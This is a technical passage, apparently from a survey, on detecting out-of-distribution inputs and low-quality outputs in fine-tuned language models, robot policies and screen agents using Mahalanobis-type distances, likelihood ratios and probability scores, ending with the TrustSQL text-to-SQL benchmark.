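Plain MD gives this input a score of 100, while training inputs average 1. Computing RMD already produces both distances, so a system could also flag any input that is unusually far from both corpora, though this would require a second threshold.

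## What fine-tuning does to the hidden states

Fine-tuning changes the hidden states used to compute MD and RMD. For classifiers, it tends to make new classes easier to detect and a new source or style harder to detect. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from RoBERTa, an encoder model whose base version has about 110 million parameters.

### New classes become easier to detect

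Early evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort requests to dialogue systems by intent, then gave it requests with intents it had never seen. On CLINC150, which has 150 known intents, MD had an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 0.971 and 12.5% for the classifier's top probability. MD also did better on the other two datasets, ROSTD and SNIPS.

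The researchers explain this by how the fine-tuned vectors are arranged. Vectors for requests with the same intent formed a compact group, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the group's mean (1 would be the same direction). The means of different intents were nearly at right angles and had almost the same length.

The means of 150 groups span at most 150 directions, far fewer than the hidden states have. ID requests therefore varied little in the remaining directions, where OOD requests stood out. This pattern did not appear in RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

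The remaining errors often involved closely related intents. For example, sending a text message was a known intent, and the system wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Others were labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's forecast that was labelled OOD in the dataset even though weather was a known intent.

### A change of source can become harder to detect

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. One test used newsgroup posts as ID data and seven other datasets as OOD data. Before fine-tuning, MD had an FPR95 of zero on six of the OOD datasets and 1.2% on the seventh. After standard fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5% across the seven. It rose more, from 0.4% to 61.8%, for a classifier of long movie reviews tested on single sentences from other movie reviews.

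The result reversed when the OOD data came from the same source as the in-distribution data. Uppaal and colleagues split one collection of news items into known and unknown categories, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877. The paper reports identical figures for two of its three training methods on this test, so one set is probably a copying error, but the third method gave almost the same result.

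Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested the two types of shift separately, with four pairs of datasets for each. The table gives the FPR95 of MD for some of the pairs and the averages over all four:

| ID data | OOD data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews | Full movie reviews | 0.0% | 91.3% |
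| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| *Average, background shifts* | | 29.9% | 81.0% |
| CLINC150 requests | Unsupported intents | 73.3% | 12.3% |
| News in known categories | News in other categories | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| *Average, new classes* | | 70.7% | 33.9% |

BERT and a larger version of RoBERTa gave the same pattern. The three papers' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest, because fine-tuning helps detect new intents, which the 2021 experiments tested, but makes it harder to detect a change of dataset, which nearly all of Uppaal and colleagues' tests involved.

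The near-perfect results without fine-tuning are partly due to easy tests. The full movie reviews averaged 230 tokens and the single sentences 19, so a detector could separate them by length alone. Missing such a shift may do little harm if the classifier still labels the inputs correctly, as Arora and colleagues' classifier did on Yelp reviews. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy often drops under background shifts, and that rejecting these inputs is the cautious choice where mistakes are serious.

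### Why training on labels has both effects

Training on labels rewards a model for separating the classes, but not for preserving other information about the text. A sentiment classifier must encode whether a review is positive, but it can lose information about the review's length or whether it came from a newspaper.

Chen and colleagues looked for this forgetting in copies of RoBERTa saved at different points during fine-tuning. For each copy, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states to predict the length of a sentence and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy tended to rise while both probes became less accurate. The AUROC for detecting full reviews fell along with the probes' accuracy.

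This is only a correlation, but a second experiment supports the explanation. Training the output layer first and then the whole model tends to preserve more of the pretrained features. This lowered the average FPR95 on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, still about twice the untuned model's 29.9%. On new classes, it raised FPR95 from 33.9% to 41.6%.

Uppaal and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, the mean vectors of the newsgroup topics were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, so the whole dataset formed one tight cluster. That makes text from other datasets easy to spot, but an unknown topic within the same dataset hard to spot. After one pass through the training data, the means were about 90 degrees apart, which matches the right angles in the 2021 experiments. Text from another dataset could now land in the space between the topic clusters.

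Shrinking an irrelevant feature is not enough to hide it from MD. If fine-tuning only applied an invertible matrix $A$ to every vector, the mean would become $A\mu$ and the covariance $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and the distance would stay the same:

$$(Az-A\mu)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Suppose an OOD text deviates by 5 in a direction that represents style, where ID texts have a variance of 1. That direction adds 25 to its MD. If fine-tuning shrinks the style feature tenfold, the deviation is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, so the direction still adds 25. But if unrelated variation adds 0.24 to the variance in that direction, the contribution falls to 0.5²/0.25 = 1. Fine-tuning therefore harms detection when other variation is large relative to what is left of the style feature, or when the network removes the feature altogether.

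### Stopping early or keeping the base model

Stopping fine-tuning early can preserve some of the information that further training would remove, sometimes with almost no drop in accuracy. After one pass through the data, Uppaal and colleagues' movie-review classifier had an accuracy of 93.8% and an FPR95 of 25.4%. After ten passes, its accuracy was 93.9% and its FPR95 was 61.8%. Stopping early would have lowered the newsgroup classifier's accuracy more. Between the first and tenth passes, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8%, while its FPR95 on sentences from news and Wikipedia rose from 22.1% to 28.5%.

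Training only the output layer avoids the damage because it leaves the base model unchanged. However, the best newsgroup classifier trained this way reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

Another option is to use the fine-tuned model for the task and keep the base model for detection. Chen and colleagues' GNOME score combines the distances from both:

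$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{base}}(x)-m_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}} + \frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{tuned}}(x)-m_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID data. The rescaling is necessary because the two distances can differ greatly in size. GNOME's average FPR95 was 36.9% on background shifts and 36.1% on new classes. It was slightly worse than the better single model on each type of shift, but much better than either model across both types.

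GNOME runs two models on every input. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, because averaging the distances from five fine-tuned models gave an overall FPR95 of 55.4%, compared with 36.5% for GNOME. GNOME's averaging does weaken a signal that appears in only one model. For example, an input whose distance is four standard deviations above the ID mean in the base model and exactly average in the fine-tuned model scores 2. Taking the maximum would give 4, but it also raises the scores of ID inputs, and in practice it did slightly worse than the mean.

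The choice of layer matters for the base model too. Chen and colleagues started with the vector of a single special token from the last layer. Averaging all tokens over the first and last layers lowered the base model's FPR95 on new classes from 70.7% to 47.5%, but raised it on background shifts from 29.9% to 36.0%.

### Larger models that write their answers

RoBERTa classifiers have a separate output layer for the classes. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned LLaMA, a decoder-only model, to write the class name as text. They report that OOD detection stayed more stable as accuracy improved with this generative training, whereas it got worse over time when they trained with a classification layer. This may be because writing a class name is closer to the model's pretraining task, so its hidden states need to change less.

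Detecting new classes also depended less on fine-tuning in larger models. Liu and colleagues treated half of the intents in a set of banking requests as OOD. Without fine-tuning, MD had an FPR95 of 56.8% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 25.5% on the 65-billion-parameter one. For travel requests, the figures were 68.0% and 18.2%. Fine-tuning still improved detection of these near shifts considerably.

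Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. Switching these matrices off recovers the base model, so a detector like GNOME would need to run each input through the model twice but wouldn't need a second full copy of it.

These experiments all use classification tasks. A summarizer has to retain far more of its input than a sentiment classifier does, so fine-tuning it may discard less information, but none of the experiments tests this.

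### Comparing the likelihoods of the base and fine-tuned models

The 2024 likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues, which replaces the background corpus with the base model, uses the change from fine-tuning as the signal. Its logarithm is a sum over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Fine-tuning makes text that resembles the training data more probable, so in-distribution inputs get low scores, and a high score suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. The method needs no class labels.

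Subtracting a text's log-probability under the fine-tuned model from its log-probability under the pre-trained model gives a score that works less well on short texts. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of in-distribution (ID) text by 0.5 per token, a 100-token ID text scores −50, but a 10-token one scores only −5. An out-of-distribution (OOD) text whose probability did not change scores 0, so the short ID text is much harder to tell apart from it.

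Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio, computed with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the 2021 method of fine-tuning RoBERTa on labels and using MD. All three tests use new intents, and the table gives AUROCs:

| ID data | Likelihood ratio, no labels | MD, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio did clearly worse only on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 150 classes give the method that uses labels much more information than the few classes in SNIPS or ROSTD.

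For question answering, the result depended on which text was scored. With a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the task was to separate competition problems from general reading-comprehension questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214, worse than chance. Scoring the model's answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 0.739. But for a model fine-tuned on law, the same score had an AUROC of 0.392 on the same OOD questions, and scoring the answer without the question gave 0.908. Only scoring the answer without the question beat chance in every test.

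The base model is also a poor reference when OOD inputs are not ordinary language. When the model was fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, the likelihood ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866, while the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone reached 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, which makes their messages improbable under both models. On the Enron emails, the ratio did far better than the likelihood alone, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.721.

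### Agents that operate screens

An agent that operates a phone or computer receives an instruction and a screenshot, and returns an action such as a tap. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a dataset of tasks in more than 70 Android apps. Their OOD data came from eight other datasets covering smartphones, computers and web browsers. They first tried existing scores, with these AUROCs (FPR95 in brackets):

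| Score | Smartphone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.671 (92.7%) | 0.575 (86.2%) | 0.574 (86.7%) |
| Top-k confidence | 0.671 (85.1%) | 0.575 (93.6%) | 0.574 (94.4%) |
| MD averaged over layers | 0.543 (98.0%) | 0.601 (85.4%) | 0.603 (89.5%) |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | 0.509 (76.5%) | 0.643 (68.7%) | 0.675 (74.6%) |
| Euclidean distance, best layer | 0.761 (48.9%) | 0.897 (45.6%) | 0.898 (31.8%) |

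Wu and colleagues generated several candidate outputs, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and took the entropy of the result, which is different from the maximum-entropy score. Top-k confidence is the probability of the most likely candidate. The two scores have the same AUROC on every platform and the same accuracy on all eight datasets, so they apparently ranked the inputs identically and amount to a single test.

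The best layer had a large advantage, but finding it required labelled OOD examples. It was the ninth of 28 layers in four of the eight datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that later layers contain more information about the task and less about the general appearance of the input. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, but showing that fine-tuning caused the difference would require a comparison with the untuned model. Wu and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis distance on the best layer alone, so the table does not show that Euclidean distance is better.

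The GEM method takes vectors from an encoder layer and measures each one's Euclidean distance from the training mean. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the training distances and accepts an input if its distance is within three standard deviations of the centre of any curve. If two curves have centres at 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 1, GEM accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23. It flags an input at 15, which a plain distance score would rank as less suspect than the training inputs at 20.

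GEM classified every input correctly in five of the eight tests, and its accuracy in the others was 99.4%, 96.9% and 89.5%. These scores may partly reflect differences between datasets, since phone and desktop screenshots look very different regardless of what the agent can do with them. Results also depended heavily on the model. With two versions of OS-Atlas, an agent model that had already been trained on most of the phone datasets, accuracy on smartphones was only 33.1%.

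Distance also predicted errors poorly within the ID data. On AITZ, the agent's actions tended to succeed more often on inputs farther from the mean. In a mixed test of AITZ and one of the OOD phone datasets, passing flagged inputs to GPT-4o raised the share of correct steps from 49.4% to 58.8%. Some of that gain may come simply from using GPT-4o, regardless of which steps it received. The test didn't include a comparison in which GPT-4o received the same number of randomly chosen steps.

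### Robot policies

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, applied MD to two fine-tuned models that control robots from camera images and instructions. X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 has 3.6 billion. Both plan a fixed number of future actions, $H$, and compute one last-layer vector $z_j$ for each. The score is the largest of their distances:

$$s = \max_{1 \le j \le H} \; (z_j-\mu_j)^{\top}(\Sigma_j+\lambda I)^{-1}(z_j-\mu_j)$$

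Each position has its own mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, and $\lambda$ is a small regularization constant. One mean and covariance for all positions worked less well. On a task with a mixer, for example, X-VLA's result on the measure in the table below was 0.74 with shared statistics and 0.98 with separate ones. Because $H$ is fixed, this maximum does not grow with output length, whereas the maximum entropy of a text can.

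The models produce actions by gradually refining random noise, which also affects the hidden states. Seligmann and colleagues therefore use the same noise sample every time they compute the vectors, so that differences in the score come from what the robot observes.

They combined this distance with a check on whether successive plans agree. A robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making another, so consecutive plans overlap, and large disagreements in the overlap suggest trouble. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

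They tested how well the detectors predicted whether the robot would fail, using six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each model and task, and a large simulated benchmark. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms. The averages for the real tasks are calculated from the results for each task.

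| Score | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest token distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Agreement between plans | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Distance and agreement combined | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Neither distance nor entropy was consistently better, but entropy required sampling 32 plans at each step, which was too slow for real-time control. The combined detector added only 1% to 2% to the running time.

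On average, agreement between plans did at least as well as the combination. The main benefit of adding the distance was speed, because the distance often signalled a problem before the robot began to move erratically. In simulation, the combined detector was clearly faster than agreement alone for X-VLA, but not for π0.5.

Both scores can miss a failure when the robot's hidden states look normal and its plans agree. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot confidently stopping too soon or ignoring its instruction.

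## How the scores compare on summarization and translation

In 2022, Ren and colleagues made the first full comparison of perplexity, MD and RMD on models that write text. They tested the BBC summarizer and a model that translates single sentences from English to French. They trained the translation model from scratch on WMT15, a large collection of sentence pairs, so for this model ID text is text from the same source as all of its training data.

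### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

The table gives AUROCs for the summarizer. The first two test sets are near shifts and the other three are far shifts. The classifier is the logistic regression that separates BBC text from C4 web pages.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
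| Average top-token probability | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Every distance reached at least 0.97 on far shifts, so the choice between them matters mainly on near shifts. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, subtracting the C4 background improved the input distance from 0.651 to 0.828, and the classifier, which used the same two sets of vectors, detected the shift almost perfectly.

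Both probability scores fell below chance on CNN and Daily Mail. Stock sentences may be part of the reason, since the summarizer could well assign a high probability to every step of a summary like "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues also ran the summarizer ten times per article with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the perplexities. The averaged score reached 0.976 on Reddit stories but still only 0.497 on CNN and Daily Mail.

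None of these results are for the maximum entropy or the minimum top-token probability. Perplexity and the average top-token probability both average over the whole output, and Hofmann and colleagues, who later added entropy to the comparison, averaged it too. A maximum or minimum could do better or worse than an average on the same summaries, but neither set of experiments compared them.

### Translations, and the legal texts again

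The next table lists most of the translation test sets in order of translation quality, measured by BLEURT. This automatic metric compares a translation with a human one and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Translations of held-out sentences from the training source scored 0.674.

| Test set | Quality | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 0.781 | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
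| News, 2014 | 0.731 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News discussions, 2015 | 0.671 | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Medical texts | 0.643 | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| IT texts | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Reddit comments | 0.565 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 0.552 | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |

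RMD beat MD on every set except the legal texts, where it scored 0.389 against 0.511. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be because the legal texts share wording with the training data. When they also counted sequences of two to four words, the legal texts' overlap was 7.7%, against 8.3% for the held-out sentences and at most 5.1% for any other set. Text that resembles the training data more than the web gets a low RMD, which would explain why RMD's score fell further than MD's.

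The result on legal texts also depended on the background corpus. Replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 lowered input RMD's AUROC on legal texts from 0.389 to 0.269, while its AUROC on every other set changed by no more than 0.05. Ren and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the choice of background. That is fair for these two corpora, but both are broad collections of web text, so the test doesn't show how a narrower background would affect the results.

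### A repeat with different results for perplexity

Hofmann and colleagues repeated both set-ups in 2026 and added average entropy and a new score based on attention pooling. They fitted the summarizer's distances to 100,000 BBC articles instead of 10,000, and left out the forum threads because that dataset had been retracted. These are their averages over four summarization sets and eight translation sets:

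| Score | AUROC, summaries | FPR95, summaries | AUROC, translations | FPR95, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 63% | 0.723 | 77% |
| Average entropy | 0.793 | 56% | 0.691 | 78% |
| Input MD | 0.884 | 40% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Output MD | 0.860 | 42% | 0.715 | 84% |
| Attention pooling, input | 0.989 | 5% | 0.748 | 75% |
| Attention pooling, output | 0.964 | 16% | 0.774 | 70% |

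On summarization, distance-based scores clearly beat token probabilities. On translation, perplexity slightly beat Mahalanobis distance, but no score did well. Even the best had a false positive rate of 70% at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR95).

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to aleatoric uncertainty. A source sentence tightly constrains its translation, so when probability is spread over many tokens, it is more likely to mean that the model is having difficulty. An article allows many equally good summaries, so the probabilities spread out even when the article is familiar.

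This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in 2022 perplexity did worse than chance on translations, with an average AUROC of 0.459 on the same eight test sets. The largest differences between 2022 and 2026 were on IT texts, where its AUROC was 0.343 and then 0.913, and on subtitles, where it was 0.359 and then 0.913. Input MD's average hardly changed, from 0.694 to 0.710.

Both groups trained the same size of Transformer on WMT15, with the same batch size of 1,024, but other details differed:

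| | 2022 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Optimizer | Adafactor | AdamW |
| Decoding | beam search with 10 candidates, adjusted for length | not stated |

Any of these could affect perplexity, and neither group tested them separately. The small standard deviations in the 2026 results don't resolve this. Perplexity on IT texts has a standard deviation of 0.00 across five runs, so the runs probably used the same translation model and don't measure how much models differ.

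How well probability scores work can also vary greatly from one translation model to another. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two copies of the multilingual model mBART, one to translate English into Russian and the other to translate English into German. They gave both models French sentences. Average entropy detected the French with an AUROC of 0.83 for the Russian model but only 0.28 for the German one, which sometimes copied the French into its output unchanged with high probability and therefore low entropy. Input MD scored 0.74 for the Russian model and 0.92 for the German one.

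The distance was more consistent, but not always better. Across four kinds of OOD input and both models, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. For the Russian model, a length-adjusted output probability did better than input MD on three of the four kinds. For summarization, however, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that a version of MD had the highest AUROC in every setting, and that probability scores sometimes did worse than chance. These results agree with both sets of PEGASUS experiments.

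Those PEGASUS experiments produced very different results for output MD. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.944 in 2022 but 0.627 in 2026, so the advantage of using the output disappeared. The two groups appear to have fitted output MD differently. Ren and colleagues used the human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe using the states from which the model generates its own output. The AUROC of output RMD changed much less, from 0.958 to 0.934.

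### What averaging the tokens hides

Mean pooling cannot separate the two-token texts that Hofmann and colleagues constructed, because the ID and OOD texts have the same average. Attention pooling addresses this by giving some tokens more weight than others.

It starts from MD written as a sum over the $d$ perpendicular directions of the training data:

$$\mathrm{MD}(\bar z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(w_j^{\top}\bar z - w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2$$

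Here $\bar z$ is the average of the token vectors, and $w_j$ is direction $j$ scaled by one over the standard deviation along it. The term $w_j^{\top}\bar z$ is the plain average of $w_j^{\top}z_s$ over the tokens $s$. Attention pooling replaces it with a weighted average:

$$a_j(Z) = \sum_{s} \frac{e^{\beta w_j^{\top} z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta w_j^{\top} z_r}}\; w_j^{\top} z_s$$

The method computes the same quantity over all training tokens together and adds up the squared differences. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to tokens that point along $w_j$. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many directions as dimensions and all texts have the same length, the result is the ordinary MD.

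In the two-token example with a single direction $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, an ID text has tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their dot products with $w$ are 2 and −2, and their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. Pooling all the training tokens also gives 1.93, so the ID text has a distance of zero. An OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both dot products are 0, so the average is 0 and the squared distance is 3.7. With $\beta = 0$, both texts would have a distance of zero.

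The method learns the directions $w_j$ from ID data by minimizing the average distance of the training texts. Minimizing this distance alone would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, so the training objective also includes the term $-\sum_j \log \|w_j\|^2$, which decreases as the vectors get longer.

When Hofmann and colleagues changed only $\beta$, from 0 to 0.25, the average AUROC on the summarizer's inputs rose from 0.841 to 0.990. This is good evidence that the unequal weights caused the improvement, since the directions were learned in both cases. But when Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the mean with the largest value in each dimension of the encoder's last layer, the AUROC fell in three of four translation tests and stayed at 1.00 in the other.

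But averaging loses less than the two-token example might suggest. With 10,000 C4 pages to train on, attention pooling reached an average AUROC of 0.999 on the summarizer's inputs. The logistic classifier reached 0.997 using only mean-pooled vectors, so the averages kept nearly all the information needed to detect these test sets. RMD reached 0.933 with the same pages. Attention pooling has a clearer advantage when there is no background corpus to train on, although Hofmann and colleagues used some C4 text to choose settings such as $\beta$.

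Scoring the input adds little computation. For a batch of 32 articles, attention pooling took 6.6 milliseconds and computing the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 28 milliseconds for the encoder and about 35 seconds for writing the summaries. A system that rejects an article based on its input score, before writing a summary, avoids almost all of the processing time.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, with its pretraining data as ID. Averaged over five kinds of OOD text, the AUROC was 0.678 for MD, 0.776 for the perplexity of the text itself and 0.867 for attention pooling. On posts from the forum 4chan, attention pooling scored 0.880 but MD scored only 0.353, which means MD tended to rank the posts as more normal than the ID text. Saghir found much the same with toxic messages.

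### Choosing which outputs to keep

Some unfamiliar inputs still get good outputs, so an operator needs more than a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. In selective generation, the system estimates the quality of each output and abstains when the estimate is low. Ren and colleagues tested this on 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median.

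They compared the marks with the scores using Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It takes every pair of summaries and subtracts the share that the score and the raters put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.256 means agreement on about 63% of pairs. In this table, positive values mean that more suspect summaries tended to be worse:

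| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicted quality best on familiar articles and became less useful as the articles became less familiar, while RMD became more useful. With only 100 summaries per dataset, correlations below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear.

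RMD's correlation of 0.385 across all four datasets partly reflects differences between the datasets. Reddit and chat summaries were much worse on average than news summaries, so a score that only identified which dataset a text came from would also correlate with quality. An operator who receives only BBC articles would gain almost nothing from RMD.

The combined score adds each output's percentile rank on the two measures:

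$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{RMD}}$$

Percentile ranks put perplexity and RMD on the same scale, so the two can be added. An output at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for RMD scores 110, which makes it slightly more suspect than one at the 60th and 40th, which scores 100. The summary "All images are copyrighted" for the Kansas City story had one of the three highest combined scores among the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

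To score inputs one at a time, a system needs a stored list of earlier scores to rank each new score against. If those scores all come from ID inputs, most far-shifted inputs will land at the top percentile for RMD, and the rank will no longer distinguish between them.

Linear regression on perplexity and the two RMDs did about as well as the sum, with a $\tau$ of 0.422 on all four datasets. Unlike the sum, it needs examples of known quality. The logistic classifier was the best at detecting text from other news publishers, but on the merged data its $\tau$ was only 0.233 on inputs and 0.213 on outputs. A score that detects unfamiliar text well can therefore still be a poor guide to which outputs to keep.

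A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary had a $\tau$ of 0.337 on BBC articles, better than any of these combinations. On the merged data, its $\tau$ was 0.381, lower than that of the sum of ranks.

For translations, Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT:

| Score | Training source | All test sets together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.147 | 0.195 |
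| Sum of percentile ranks | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Here perplexity beat the distance on the merged data as well. On IT texts its $\tau$ was 0.225, so it could help to rank their translations even though it could not tell these texts from familiar ones (its AUROC was only 0.343).

The researchers then removed outputs gradually, starting with the most suspect. The combined score removed Reddit and chat summaries first and kept nearly all the news summaries until the system was abstaining on 30% of inputs. Among the translations, it removed those of the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles early, and those of legal texts were among the last removed. Filtering with RMD alone left better translations than filtering with perplexity only when the system abstained on more than about 65% of inputs.

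Later work on larger models also supports combining the two kinds of score, but with a different distance. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On most of their 11 datasets, rejecting answers by the MD or RMD of a mean-pooled vector was no better than rejecting them at random.

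They got better results by computing a distance for every token and averaging the distances. This would also solve the two-token example, because the OOD tokens lie where there are no ID tokens. They fitted the distances only to tokens from good answers, so a high score means that an answer differs from the model's good answers, rather than from its training data. A regression then combined the distances from all layers.

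They measured success on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. The table shows Llama's results on summaries, with quality measured by word overlap with a human summary:

| Score | BBC | Chat | CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | −0.343 | 0.452 | 0.021 |
| Perplexity | −0.384 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Token-level RMD | 0.389 | 0.338 | 0.138 |
| Token-level RMD and output probability, by regression | 0.372 | 0.383 | 0.135 |

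On BBC articles, perplexity predicted the general model's output quality worse than random, though it had been the better predictor for the fine-tuned PEGASUS. So the finding that perplexity predicts quality on familiar articles may not hold for a general model given the same task.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) extends the approach with two distances per token, one to features of correct predictions and one to features of incorrect ones. It also trains a calibrator to combine the distances with the model's confidence.

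A trained combination can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their regression on samples from every dataset except the chat summaries, then tested it on the chat summaries. Its result fell from 0.383 to 0.207, well below the 0.452 that output probability reached without training.

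## All four scores on text-to-SQL: the TrustSQL benchmark

The summarization and translation experiments did not test the maximum entropy or the minimum top-token probability. *TrustSQL*, the 2024 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, compares both scores with MD and RMD on the same fine-tuned model. The earlier of its two versions uses T5-large (about 0.8 billion parameters), and the later one uses T5-3B (3 billion). Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

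### The task and the questions

In TrustSQL, a system receives a question and a database schema, which lists the tables and columns. It must either return an SQL query or abstain. It should abstain if the database cannot answer the question or if its own query would be wrong. A score therefore has to detect both unfamiliar questions and the model's mistakes on ordinary ones.

The questions come from four existing datasets:

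| Dataset | Subject | Training questions | Answerable test questions | Unanswerable test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | many unrelated databases | 7,000 | 527 | 525 |
| ATIS | flights | 1,114 | 476 | 476 |
| Advising | university courses | 1,170 | 533 | 533 |
| EHRSQL | hospital records | 4,674 | 934 | 934 |

Spider's test databases do not appear in the training data. The other three datasets use one database each, but some of their test questions need an SQL structure that the model never saw in training. Even the answerable questions therefore involve some distribution shift.

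Lee and colleagues added five kinds of unanswerable question:

- **Similar column.** The question needs a column that does not exist but resembles one in another table, such as the age of a professional when the database records only the ages of dogs.
- **Related column.** The missing column would fit naturally into the database, such as the duration of a song.
- **Unrelated column.** The missing column comes from a different database, such as a product category in a table of battles.
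- **Beyond SQL.** The data exist, but a query alone cannot do what the user wants, such as drawing a pie chart.
- **Out of domain.** The question comes from a general question-answering dataset and has nothing to do with the database.

The first three are near shifts, since they ask for data in the usual way, and the out-of-domain questions are a far shift. All five kinds appear only in the test sets, so they can't be used to train the model or set the threshold. They make up half of each test set, probably a far larger share than most real systems would receive.

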